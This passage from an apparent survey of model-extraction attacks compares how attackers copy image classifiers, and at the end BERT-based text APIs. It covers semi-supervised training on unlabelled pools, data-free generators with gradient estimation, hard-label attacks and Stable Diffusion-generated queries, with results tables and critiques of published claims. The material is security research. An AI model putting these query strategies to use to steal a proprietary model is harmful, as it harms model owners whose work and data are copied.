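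| Victim's task | Training | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Queried images only | 53.35% | 73.47% | 86.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 87.98% | 90.63% | 93.29% |
| SVHN | Queried images only | 79.25% | 89.47% | 94.25% |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 95.82% | 96.87% | 97.07% |

On both tasks, MixMatch with 250 queries beat ordinary training with 4,000. Fidelity exceeded accuracy by less than one point in every case. Images never sent to the victim helped less as the number of queries grew, adding almost 35 points on CIFAR-10 at 250 queries but only about seven at 4,000.

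The victim contributed little to this success. Berthelot and colleagues trained MixMatch on 250 true labels and got 88.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 96.22% on SVHN, about the same as Jagielski and colleagues got from 250 victim labels. So a thief who already had the images could have labelled 250 of them by hand and trained an equally good model. For images this easy to recognise, the labelling would take an afternoon at most. The attack is more of a threat where labelling takes an expert, as with medical scans.

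### The ImageNet result

Jagielski and colleagues changed both the victim and the method for their largest experiment. The victim was a network with 193 million weights that had been trained on a billion Instagram photographs and sorted pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The right class was among its five most likely for 97.2% of test images, a measure called top-5 accuracy. The attacker queried the victim with a tenth of ImageNet's training images, about 130,000, and received soft labels.

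The attacker used a rotation loss instead of MixMatch. The surrogate sees each image upright and turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and a second output predicts the rotation. This needs no labels, so the attacker can also use the unsent images for this training. To predict how far a photograph of a dog has been turned, a network has to learn something about the shape of dogs, which also helps it classify the image.

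In their conference talk, Jagielski and colleagues present the result as a rise from 83.5% to 86.17% with about 140,000 queries. The full results show that only half of this rise came from images that were never sent to the victim.

| Surrogate | ImageNet's own labels | Victim's labels | ImageNet's labels and rotation | Victim's labels and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.86% | 82.71% | 82.27% | 82.76% |
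| ResNet-200 | 83.50% | 84.81% | 85.10% | 86.17% |

The 83.50% baseline was trained on ImageNet's published labels, without using the victim. Using the victim's labels instead added 1.31 points, and the rotation loss added another 1.36. On the smaller ResNet-50, the rotation loss added only 0.05 points.

Querying all 1.3 million ImageNet images raised the ResNet-200 surrogate to 94.26%. Training on the unsent images therefore recovered about a seventh of what the attacker lost by not querying them. On CIFAR-10, it had closed most of the gap between the surrogate and the victim. Jagielski and colleagues expected the ImageNet gains to grow as semi-supervised methods for ImageNet improved.

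### Where the unlabelled images came from

In the CIFAR-10 and SVHN experiments, the unlabelled pool was the victim's own training set with the labels removed. The attacker held all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images or all 73,257 SVHN images, so the attack reduced the number of queries but not the amount of data required. Jagielski and colleagues wanted to test whether a few queries are enough for an attacker who already has suitable images, and the set-up is reasonable for that purpose. It doesn't show how well the attack works when the attacker has to gather images elsewhere. In the ImageNet experiment, too, the pool came from the same collection as the test images.

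The choice of baseline also makes the gains look larger. A surrogate that scores 53.35% after 250 queries was probably trained from scratch, and few attackers would do that when good public networks are available. The pre-trained ResNet-18 that Oliynyk and colleagues used reached 82.31% with 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries and hard labels, about halfway between the 73.47% and 90.63% in the table above. This comparison is rough because the victims and networks differ, but *RealMix* (2019), a paper on semi-supervised learning with imperfect data, also notes that starting from a pre-trained network often works better than semi-supervised training.

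Tuning may also require labelled data. Berthelot and colleagues used 5,000 labelled images to choose MixMatch's settings, twenty times as many as the 250 they then trained on. An attacker can copy the published settings for CIFAR-10, but may need extra queries to find new ones for an unfamiliar task.

### Learning from the pool before querying

Genç (2024), in *Improving Low-Budget Semi-Supervised Approaches for Model Extraction Attacks*, a doctoral thesis, tried a different way of using the pool, with victims that return only hard labels:

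1. The attacker trains a network on the whole pool with SimCLR, which makes two altered copies of every image and teaches the network to describe them alike and to describe copies of different images differently.
2. The attacker queries a small set of images and fine-tunes the network on the answers.
3. This first surrogate labels the unsent images, and the attacker keeps the labels it assigns with high confidence.
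4. Every remaining image takes the label of the most similar image that already has one.
5. The final surrogate trains on all of these labels.

The table separates the two contributions. "Guessed labels" refers to steps 3 to 5.

| Victim (accuracy) | Queries | Queried images only | With SimCLR | With SimCLR and guessed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (94.40%) | 250 | 48.78% | 84.95% | 86.00% |
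| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 68.99% | 88.90% | 90.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 83.93% | 91.01% | 91.93% |
| SVHN (94.90%) | 1,000 | 70.87% | 74.80% | 80.29% |
| SVHN | 2,000 | 78.59% | 76.09% | 82.08% |
| SVHN | 4,000 | 84.00% | 87.12% | 90.27% |

On CIFAR-10, nearly all the benefit came from SimCLR, and the guessed labels added only one or two points. On house numbers, SimCLR helped much less, and did harm at 2,000 queries, while the guessed labels added three to six points. SimCLR may suit photographs of objects better than street numbers, though the thesis doesn't test this.

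Label quality made surprisingly little difference to the surrogate. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 queries and a strict confidence threshold of 0.98, the attacker kept 44,328 images, 98.34% of them correctly labelled. Without a threshold, the attacker had 54,000 images, 92.82% of them correctly labelled. The surrogates trained on these two sets reached 91.48% and 91.18%, respectively. The strict threshold removes mislabelled images, but it also removes the unfamiliar images that the surrogate could learn most from.

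Genç took the CIFAR-10 queries from the test set so that they would not overlap with the victim's training data. However, the unlabelled pool was the 50,000 images the victim had trained on, so this attacker held as much of the owner's data as the attacker in Jagielski and colleagues' study.

Genç claims that the thesis's method outperforms MixMatch, which is doubtful. With queries from the training set, as in the earlier study, Genç's surrogates reached 87.68%, 90.36% and 92.50% at 250, 1,000 and 4,000 queries, each slightly below the corresponding MixMatch result. The claim depends on measuring how far each surrogate falls short of its own victim, and Genç's victim was 1.35 points less accurate than the earlier study's. Genç's method does have the advantage of needing only hard labels, whereas Jagielski and colleagues assumed soft ones.

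### Pools from outside the victim's data

In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2024), Raj, Swaika and colleagues note that earlier results left unclear whether images never sent to the victim help when they differ from the victim's data. They attacked two ultrasound classifiers that returned only hard labels, using public scans from other collections and a budget of 5,000 queries.

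The QueryWise method first trains an ordinary surrogate, called the anchor, on the queried scans. A second network, the student, then trains on the queried and unsent scans together. For each unsent scan, the student is trained to match a mixture of the anchor's prediction and that of a teacher, a network whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The method ignores scans on which the anchor is less than 95% confident, and it gives more weight to rare classes because a victim tends to assign outside images to only a few of its classes.

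The main victim detects gallbladder cancer and was 90.16% accurate. The attacker's pool was 15,800 frames from 64 ultrasound videos.

| Surrogate | Queried scans only | With QueryWise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random queries | 66.39% | 71.31% |
| ResNet-50, K-center queries | 71.31% | 72.95% |
| Inception-v3, random queries | 69.67% | 70.49% |
| ViT, random queries | 62.30% | 65.57% |
| DeiT, random queries | 71.31% | 77.05% |

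Accuracy rose in all five cases, but the test set was small. Every percentage in the table is a whole multiple of 1/122, so the set almost certainly had 122 scans, and the gains were between one and seven more scans classified correctly. FixMatch, a standard semi-supervised method, lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy to 65.57%, or one fewer correct scan. Raj and colleagues stress that their best surrogate beat a radiologist who scored 70%, but the same network had already reached 71.31% without any unsent scans, so the comparison is little evidence of the pool's value.

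The gains may have been modest partly because neighbouring video frames look much alike. After 5,000 queries, most of the remaining 10,800 frames probably closely resembled one the victim had already labelled.

The other victim sorted lung scans into COVID-19, pneumonia and healthy, with 89.91% accuracy. A supplement to *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, posted in 2025, shows that QueryWise lowered the surrogate's accuracy on this task from 65.97% to 63.87%, though fidelity rose slightly, from 70.59% to 71.22%. The unsent scans also made the surrogate worse at recognising COVID-19, which was already its weakest class. It recognised 40.13% of the COVID-19 scans before QueryWise and 33.12% after, compared with 83.43% for the victim.

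Genç's thesis also attacks a victim trained to detect pneumonia on one collection of chest X-rays, using a different collection of children's X-rays from a hospital in Guangzhou. With 600 queries and a network pre-trained on ImageNet, the surrogate reached 85.73% accuracy. Adding 4,616 unsent X-rays with guessed labels raised this to 88.78%, or 19 more correct answers out of 624. The queried X-rays were split evenly between healthy and sick children, which an attacker without labels could not have arranged.

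*Army of Thieves* (Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) uses a pool much further from the victims' tasks, the 1.2 million general photographs in ImageNet. The attacker trains five different pre-trained networks and uses 30,000 hard-label queries on pictures about which the networks are uncertain or disagree. After the last query, the attacker mirrors each unsent picture and discards it if the networks' predictions change. If all five networks predict the same class for a remaining picture with at least 90% confidence, the attacker adds it to the training set with that class as its label.

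| Victim's task | Victim | Chosen by uncertainty | With unsent pictures | Chosen by disagreement | With unsent pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.18% | 81.90% | 82.50% | 82.93% | 83.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.38% | 48.62% | 50.09% | 47.86% | 49.90% |
| Objects (Caltech256) | 78.43% | 62.76% | 60.81% | 64.75% | 62.57% |
| Birds (CUBS200) | 77.11% | 38.83% | 39.29% | 33.32% | 30.79% |

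Adding the unsent pictures changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +2.0 points. Their difference from the victim's task cannot fully explain the losses, since Caltech256 shares 42% of its classes with ImageNet and accuracy on it still fell by about two points both times. Jindal and colleagues attribute the losses to class imbalance. The networks are most confident about classes that were already common among the queries, so the added pictures reinforce those classes and the surrogate forgets the rest.

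The gains were probably also small because they admitted at most 100 unsent pictures per class to limit imbalance. For CIFAR-10, that means 1,000 pictures out of more than a million, so we can infer little about what heavier use of the pool would do. The choice of network mattered more. One of the five, EfficientNet-B2, reached 87.61% on CIFAR-10 by itself, several points above the group's vote.

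*SwiftThief* (Lee, Han and Lee, 2024) trains the surrogate on all the unsent public images throughout the attack. The surrogate learns to produce similar representations for two altered copies of each image, while also learning from the victim's soft labels. Lee and colleagues report that it matches the best earlier attacks with less than half the queries. Part of that reduction comes from other changes, such as choosing queries that the victim is likely to place in rare classes. They also say that, in their experience, MixMatch-style attacks may be less effective than the original experiments suggest when the attacker has no samples from the victim's distribution.

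MixMatch has a better record in tests on commercial services. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023) reports that it generally raised fidelity across several services and datasets when the query budget was small. The same surrogates agreed with the victim less often on adversarial examples, in one comparison by 2.9%. The suggested cause is that blending images smooths the surrogate's decision boundaries. MixMatch is therefore better suited to stealing a model than to studying its weaknesses.

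### When the pool drifts from the task

In the earlier example, the victim returned 0.55 for cat, 0.35 for truck and 0.10 for ship on a photograph of a sofa. If the attacker never sends the photograph and the surrogate happens to predict the same probabilities, MixMatch sharpens them to 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02. The surrogate then trains on a more confident cat label that did not come from the victim. Sharpening helps when every image belongs to one of the classes, but with unrelated images it erases the detail in the probabilities that made the images worth querying.

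Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of mismatched unlabelled data outside model extraction in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*. They trained classifiers for CIFAR-10's six animal classes with 400 labels per class, and varied how many of the unlabelled images showed vehicles. With enough mismatch, some semi-supervised methods did worse than a model trained on the labelled images alone. *Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Image Classification with Distribution Mismatch* (2022), a survey, also describes a considerable loss of performance in typical methods.

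These findings don't transfer directly to extraction. Oliver and colleagues used labelled images that fitted the task and unlabelled ones that did not. An attacker with an ImageNet pool draws both the queried and the unsent images from that pool, so they resemble each other, but the pool as a whole doesn't match the victim's task. The unsent images may help the surrogate imitate the victim on ImageNet images without making it any better on birds.

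Mild drift between the labelled and unlabelled data seems harmless. Berthelot and colleagues tested MixMatch on STL-10, where the 100,000 unlabelled images have a slightly different distribution from the labelled ones, and still reached 89.82% accuracy with 1,000 labels. Some methods also cope with severe drift. RealMix improved on purely supervised training even when the labelled and unlabelled images had no classes in common. *AuxMix* (2022) reports gains from unlabelled photographs of birds, a smaller version of ImageNet and even random noise.

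Raj and colleagues' supplement has the most encouraging extraction results for an attacker without the victim's data. With 5,000 queries, QueryWise improved 10 of 12 surrogates for six ordinary image tasks. On CIFAR-10 with random queries, it raised accuracy from 65.89% to 73.07%. MixMatch gained about as much at 4,000 queries with the victim's own training set, but its surrogate reached 93.29%, twenty points higher. The supplement doesn't name the pool behind the QueryWise results, so it is hard to say how far that pool had drifted from the victim's data.

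Xiao and colleagues' MExMI comes closest to a controlled test. Training on unsent images added 1.7 points of fidelity when none of the image pool came from the victim's training set, and 3.9 points when a third of it did.

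## Generated queries when the attacker has no data

An attacker with no images can train a second network, called a generator, to make queries by turning lists of random numbers into pictures. At first the pictures are noise, but the generator gradually learns from the victim's answers which pictures the surrogate still gets wrong. The first attacks of this kind copied CIFAR-10 classifiers well but needed tens of millions of queries. Some later attackers avoid most of those queries by using a public image generator already trained on real photographs.

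### A contest between generator and surrogate

The two networks have opposite goals. The generator is rewarded for images on which surrogate and victim disagree, and the surrogate learns to agree with the victim on those images. Once it does, the generator has to find other images that still cause disagreement. Let $z$ be the list of random numbers, $G(z)$ the picture made from it, and $\mathcal{L}(x)$ the disagreement between victim and surrogate on picture $x$. The contest is then

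$$\min_{\hat f}\;\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathcal{L}(G(z))\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over random draws of $z$. The attacker alternates between the two, for example with one training step for the generator and then five for the surrogate. Nothing in the objective rewards realism. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, saw no resemblance between CIFAR-10 and the images their generator made late in the attack.

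Their attack is known as DFME. The attack in *MAZE*, from the same year, uses the same contest but measures disagreement differently, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\log\frac{p_k}{\hat p_k}$$

Truong and colleagues argue that this divergence stops guiding the generator as the surrogate improves. If the victim's probability for class $k$ is $1+\delta_k$ times the surrogate's, class $k$'s contribution to the slope of the divergence is roughly proportional to $\delta_k$, which shrinks to zero as the models converge. They instead add up the absolute differences between the two models' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. The slope of that sum has no such shrinking factor. They concede that this argument is not a rigorous proof, but on CIFAR-10 the surrogate reached 88.1% accuracy with logits and 76.7% with the divergence.

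A service returns probabilities, so the attacker has to recover the logits from them. Taking logarithms gives the logits up to an unknown constant. Subtracting the average removes that constant if the true logits average about zero, as they did in three networks that the researchers checked. For example, probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 have logarithms of −0.36, −1.39 and −3.00, which average −1.58, so the recovered logits are 1.22, 0.19 and −1.42. Without the subtraction, accuracy fell to 73.2%.

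### Estimating the victim's gradient

To improve a picture, the generator needs the gradient of the disagreement between the surrogate and the victim, meaning how much the disagreement would change if each pixel changed. The attacker can compute how the surrogate's output would change, but the change in the victim's output depends on weights the attacker can't see.

Both attacks estimate the gradient by sending slightly altered copies of the picture, a method called forward differences:

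$$\hat\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{\mathcal{L}(x+\epsilon u_i)-\mathcal{L}(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is a random direction, meaning a small random change to every pixel, $\epsilon$ is a step size of 0.001, and $d$ is the number of pixel values, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture. If the disagreement is 1.200 on the original picture and 1.203 on the altered one, the slope in that direction is 0.003 / 0.001 = 3, so changing the picture further that way should increase the disagreement. The attacker averages the results over $m$ directions and uses the estimate to adjust the generator's weights. Estimating the gradient for the weights directly would take far more queries, because the generator has millions of weights.

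Each picture used to train the generator therefore costs $m+1$ queries, one for the original and one for each altered copy. A picture used to train the surrogate costs one. With batches of $B$ pictures, $n_G$ generator steps and $n_S$ surrogate steps, a full cycle costs

$$B\,\big(n_G(m+1)+n_S\big)$$

*MAZE* by default uses 128 pictures per batch, ten directions, one generator step and five surrogate steps, which takes 128 × (11 + 5) = 2,048 queries. Only 640 of these train the surrogate.

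Truong and colleagues tested whether better estimates are worth the extra queries. The table shows how many queries it took to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Directions per picture | Share of queries that train the surrogate | Queries to reach 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 10.04 million |
| 3 | 56% | 10.02 million |
| 5 | 45% | 16.33 million |
| 8 | 36% | 13.80 million |
| 10 | 31% | 20.00 million |

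Estimating the gradient from a single direction worked about as well as using three and took half as many queries as using ten. An estimate from one direction is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, but it still points towards more disagreement. When the researchers reversed the estimate at random half the time, the surrogate never got past 20%.

*MAZE* reports a different result. With 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, ten directions worked better than one, five or twenty. The attack uses the divergence, whose weaker signal may need a more precise estimate. Even so, precision seems to matter little overall. Giving the generator the victim's true gradient raised accuracy by only 3.8% on average at reduced query budgets, and made almost no difference at 30 million queries.

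### Accuracy after millions of queries

Both attacks assume soft labels. They produced these surrogates:

| Victim's task | Attack | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DFME | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | DFME | 30 million | 95.5% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAZE | 30 million | 92.26% | 89.85% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | DFME | 2 million | 96.2% | 95.2% |
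| House numbers (SVHN) | MAZE | 30 million | 95.25% | 94.32% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | MAZE | 30 million | 97.43% | 88.31% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | MAZE | 30 million | 91.04% | 82.9% |

The surrogates are good, but training them takes an enormous number of queries. Orekondy and colleagues found services charging $1 to $2 per thousand queries, so 20 million would cost $20,000 to $40,000. The query counts also leave out tuning, and Truong and colleagues warn that accuracy can be sensitive to the settings. An attacker with no real images would have trouble tuning anyway, because they would have nothing realistic to test the surrogate on.

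The published results for MAZE are in some doubt. Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce the attack without the original code, which its authors declined to share. Their surrogate reached 45.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 million queries, 44 points below the published figure. They used fewer queries than the original experiment, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. An error in their reproduction could. Later papers sometimes list 45.6% as MAZE's accuracy without mentioning the original figure.

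### How poorly a dissimilar dataset serves

Truong and colleagues justify the expense by arguing that public images are a poor substitute unless they resemble the victim's data. To show this, they attacked two victims with several datasets, using soft labels and at most 50,000 different images. The table gives the surrogates' accuracy.

| Images sent | CIFAR-10 victim (95.5%) | SVHN victim (96.2%) |
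|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | – |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

Images of house numbers and handwritten digits worked badly as queries for copying a CIFAR-10 classifier. CIFAR-100 images worked well, but they come from the same larger collection of photographs as CIFAR-10. The classifier trained on SVHN, the house-number dataset, was easy to copy with almost any queries, including noise, which had failed in the earlier tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST classifiers. The researchers conclude that similarity between the queries and the victim's training data is critical for complex tasks but not for simple ones.

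The experiment doesn't show whether datasets fail because they differ from the victim's training data or because their images lack variety. Both datasets that failed on CIFAR-10 contain only digits, and Atli and colleagues had shown with retinal photographs that a uniform set of images reveals little. With 100,000 varied ImageNet photographs, they got 88.2% accuracy from a comparable CIFAR-10 victim, the same as DFME got with 200 times as many queries. Their pre-trained surrogate and ImageNet's overlap with CIFAR-10 gave them an advantage, but most attackers can download both ImageNet and a pre-trained network.

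*MAZE* reports similar results. On traffic signs, a surrogate trained on the victim's answers to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, none of which show traffic signs, reached 89.86%, slightly more than the 88.31% from 30 million generated queries. On clothing, generated queries did much better than the public alternative, handwritten digits (82.9% against 47.26%). A generator trained from scratch therefore makes sense mainly for an attacker who can't find any varied collection of images that the victim will accept.

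### Hard labels and an image prior

Forward differences work badly when the victim returns only hard labels. Changing each pixel by a tiny amount almost never changes the top class, so querying the altered copy provides no new information about the victim. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) avoids the problem by training the generator on the surrogate's gradients, which requires no queries to the victim, so all of the victim's answers are used to train the surrogate.

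Their generator doesn't look for disagreement. It has two other goals. One is to make pictures that a third network, the discriminator, can't tell apart from a set of example images. The researchers call these examples a weak image prior, because they only need to show roughly what pictures look like. The other is to cover the victim's classes evenly. If $\alpha_k$ is the surrogate's average probability for class $k$ over a batch, the generator minimises

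$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\log\alpha_k$$

which is smallest when every class has the same average. This second goal raised accuracy by about six points.

The attack has four stages:

1. The attacker trains the generator on the example images, without querying the victim.
2. The victim labels 50,000 images, and the attacker trains a first surrogate on them.
3. The attacker uses this surrogate to make the generator's output more varied, then trains a new surrogate with another 50,000 queries.
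4. Generator and surrogate train in turn until the attacker has spent a further 8 million queries.

An earlier hard-label method, ZSDB3KD, needed 4 billion queries. The table shows accuracy against a CIFAR-10 victim whose own accuracy is 95.59%. The soft-label version used 20 million queries.

| Example images | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-drawn shapes | 84.51% | 91.24% |
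| 10 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes | 85.53% | 90.88% |
| 40 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes | 92.06% | 93.96% |

The shapes were triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles on a plain background, so the first row applies to an attacker with no photographs. The surrogate came within 11 points of the victim using only hard labels, which is impressive.

The third row is less surprising because forty CIFAR-100 classes contain about 20,000 training photographs from the same source as the victim's. These photographs show none of the victim's ten classes, but they are a strong prior because they match its data in size, style and composition. An attacker who has them could also send them to the victim directly. The examples mattered even more for a victim with a hundred classes. With 10 million queries, the surrogate of a CIFAR-100 classifier reached 72.83% accuracy when the examples were CIFAR-10 photographs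 and 43.56% when they were shapes, compared with 78.52% for the victim.

A few of the victim's own training images also help the attacker. An extension of the attack in *MAZE* uses 100 of them to make the generator's output more realistic. Its surrogates reached 97% to 100% of the victim's accuracy, and it cut the number of queries by a factor of 2 to 24.

Later work has refined the generator but still needs millions of queries. According to *CaBaGe* (2024), a paper on training several generators together, DisGUIDE trains its generator on the difference between surrogates' predictions, and IDEAL sends only the generated images on which the surrogate is most confident. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) also uses two surrogates. With 20 million queries, it reached 91.34% on CIFAR-10 with soft labels but only 78.72% with hard labels, according to *Attackers Can Do Better*.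 The hard-label attack in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) still had a budget of 10 million queries for CIFAR-10.

### Pictures from a text-to-image model

An attacker with no data can use a public text-to-image model to generate recognisable images of a class, such as frogs, before querying the target model. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as their third data source, alongside CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 images. Their prompts named each class or a type within it. For birds they listed about thirty kinds, including ostrich, owl and hummingbird, because "bird photo" kept producing birds of the same size and colour. A second prompt listed things to avoid, such as extra limbs and blurry backgrounds.

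The table gives the accuracy of pre-trained ResNet-18 surrogates against the victim with 93.61% accuracy, which returned hard labels.

| Queries | Random choice | Active learning | Adversarial augmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66.06% | 68.30% | 65.69% | 65.71% |
| 5,000 | 69.44% | 72.75% | 70.75% | 74.34% |
| 10,000 | 73.72% | 78.51% | 76.16% | 75.70% |
| 20,000 | 76.31% | 78.91% | 76.29% | 77.90% |
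| 45,000 | 77.10% | – | 77.96% | 77.41% |

The active learning method was a version of Pal and colleagues' combined rule. For two of the three victims, including the pre-trained one, 10,000 queries chosen this way gave a better surrogate than all 45,000 images did. For the SimpleNet victim, accuracy was 76.64% with 10,000 chosen images and 78.88% with the full set. Across the three victims, active learning raised accuracy in 9 of 12 cases.

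Adversarial augmentation did worse. In each round, half of the new queries were copies of the other half, altered just enough to change the surrogate's prediction. This lowered accuracy in 10 of 15 cases, including all five against SimpleNet, but raised it by up to three points in the others. The alterations were tiny, so the attacker was probably using half the queries on near-duplicates.

Some of these differences may be chance. Against the pre-trained victim, accuracy with randomly chosen images fell from 71.97% at 5,000 queries to 69.01% at 20,000. More labelled images shouldn't lower accuracy that much, so a gain of two or three points is weak evidence of a real difference.

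Oliynyk and colleagues stress that earlier data-free attacks needed millions of queries for similar results. Their 78.51% is six points lower than Sanyal and colleagues' result for shapes but took about 800 times fewer queries. But much of that reduction comes from pre-training. A SimpleNet surrogate trained from scratch on the same kind of images reached only 24.39% with 1,000 queries and 43.02% with 10,000.

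### How little the victim may contribute

When an attacker prompts an image generator for a picture of a frog, the prompt already supplies the label. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, the victim with 93.61% accuracy predicted the prompted class for 91.40% of the generated validation images. The attacker could therefore have trained a similar classifier on the prompt labels, without querying the victim. Oliynyk and colleagues did not report how such a classifier compares with the surrogate trained on the victim's labels.

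*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures from prompts made up of "a photo of a" and the class name. The attack trained a surrogate on these pictures with the prompts as labels, then fine-tuned it on the victim's hard labels for some of them. It was tested on CIFAR-10.

| Queries | Surrogate's accuracy |
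|---|---|
| 0 | 80.6% |
| 5,000 | 81.51% |
| 200,000 | 87.86% |
| (Victim) | about 93% |

The first 5,000 queries added about one point. (The paper's text attributes 87% to them, which contradicts its results table.) Querying the victim helped more on CIFAR-100, where the surrogate's accuracy rose from 45.5% with no queries to 60.51% with 150,000. The victim's accuracy was 79.89%. With a hundred classes, a class name is probably a weaker guide to which pictures the owner put in that class.

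Shi and colleagues present their results as a large improvement in query efficiency, because DFME, MAZE and similar attacks scored between 10% and 13% with 5,000 queries. But those attacks had barely begun to train their generators after 5,000 queries, so the comparison mostly reflects the value of Stable Diffusion. The more relevant baseline is the 80.6% the attacker reached before querying the victim. An attacker who only wants a working classifier could stop there, while one who wants to reproduce the victim's particular behaviour has more use for the queries.

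### Steering the generator with the victim's answers

Thesia and Suthar use the victim to decide what Stable Diffusion should draw. Their attack, DiMEx, searches the model's latent space, the lists of numbers from which it produces pictures. Each round has four steps:

1. A statistical model of the answers so far proposes a promising point in a small random slice of the latent space.
2. The attacker adds random noise to that point to get a cluster of nearby points, and Stable Diffusion turns them into pictures.
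3. The victim labels the pictures, which join the surrogate's training set.
4. The attacker updates the statistical model, so that the next round favours regions where the victim is uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its answer.

The aim is to avoid the "cold start", in which an untrained generator wastes thousands of queries on noise. With 2,000 queries, the surrogate agreed with an SVHN victim on 52.1% of images, over 16% better than attacks with untrained generators. The surrogate was still a poor copy. Jagielski and colleagues' surrogate reached 79.25% accuracy on the same task after ordinary training on 250 real house numbers, although that training used soft labels.

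The description of DiMEx also doesn't explain how its search could work when the victim returns only its top class, as Thesia and Suthar state it does in their experiments. The entropy of a hard label is always zero, so the search would have nothing to maximise. The search needs either soft labels or a substitute for the victim's uncertainty, such as how often the label changes within a cluster.

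Other attacks use diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* lists LCA (2025), which alters points in Stable Diffusion's latent space and uses membership inference to help select among them, and DFMS-DG (2024), which combines diffusion with a GAN to get more varied queries.

### Whether a web-trained generator makes an attack data-free

These attacks are data-free only in the looser sense that Oliynyk and colleagues use in their survey. Against a CIFAR-10 victim, they even depend indirectly on in-domain data, because Stable Diffusion's ability to generate images of frogs comes from training on pictures of frogs.

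One argument for saying that this attacker has no data is that the attacker doesn't have to collect any. Anyone can download the generator, and it can produce any number of images, with equal numbers per class. The images also look like those ordinary customers submit, so a provider that blocks unusual queries would have little reason to block them.

An attacker who can write "a photo of a frog" in a prompt can also type it into an image search. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, 10,000 randomly chosen CINIC-10 photographs gave 84.83% accuracy, six percentage points more than 10,000 carefully selected generated images. The prompts also require the attacker to know the victim's classes, which Knockoff Nets does not. Oliynyk and colleagues warn that naming types within a class can mislead the surrogate if the attacker wrongly guesses which types the owner included. It makes more sense to treat generated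 images as lower-quality in-domain data and compare these attacks with those that use real in-domain photographs.

The distinction matters most for specialised victims, such as classifiers of medical scans. Thesia and Suthar had such victims in mind for DiMEx, but they tested it on house numbers, traffic signs and three sets of everyday objects and animals. The web images used to train a generator probably include few examples of a rare type of scan, for the same reason the attacker can't find any. DFME and the shapes version of Sanyal and colleagues' attack don't depend on such examples, but their results also come from small, everyday pictures.

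## Text, graph and language-model victims

Nearly all the results so far come from image classifiers. Attackers can have the same kinds of data for other victim models, but what counts as in-distribution, unrelated or synthetic depends on the type of input.

| Victim | In-distribution data | Unrelated data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative | Film reviews from the owner's collection | Sentences from Wikipedia | Random strings of words |
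| Graph model that sorts research papers by subject | Papers from the same citation network | Users of a social network | Real papers with guessed features |
| Model that predicts income from census records | Records from the same census | Hardly exists | Made-up records |
| Chatbot | Real conversations with its users | Depends on the skill the attacker wants | Prompts that a model wrote |

A census model accepts only records with the right columns, such as age, education and weekly hours, so an attacker can't send it data from another task. A chatbot accepts any text, so whether a query counts as in-domain depends on what the attacker wants to copy. Cooking questions are in-domain for an attacker who wants a recipe assistant, but unrelated for one who wants the chatbot's programming skill.

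### Nonsense text as queries

An attacker with no text for the victim's task can send it random words. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tried this on victims built from BERT, a language model Google trained to fill in missing words and released. BERT is tiny by current standards, so the study is now mostly of historical interest, but it compared two sources of text over a wide range of query budgets.

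The victim's owner adds a small output layer to BERT and trains the whole network on examples of one task. The attacker does this too, starting from the same public weights, but trains on the victim's answers. The random queries are words from Wikipedia's vocabulary in no meaningful order. The Wikipedia queries are real sentences or paragraphs, though for two of the tasks the attacker replaces rare words with random common ones.

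Some tasks need two pieces of text. One victim classified whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, so the attacker made the second sentence by replacing three words of the first. Two other victims answered questions about a passage, and the attacker made each question by picking random words from the passage and putting a word such as "what" or "is" in front.

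In the table, 1× means as many queries as the victim had training examples. The last column is for a model trained on a tenth of the real examples with their true labels.

| Task (queries at 1×) | Victim | Random, 0.1× | Random, 1× | Random, 10× | Wikipedia, 0.1× | Wikipedia, 1× | Wikipedia, 10× | Real data, 0.1× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, SST2 (67,349) | 93.1 | 75.9 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 89.6 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 90.4 |
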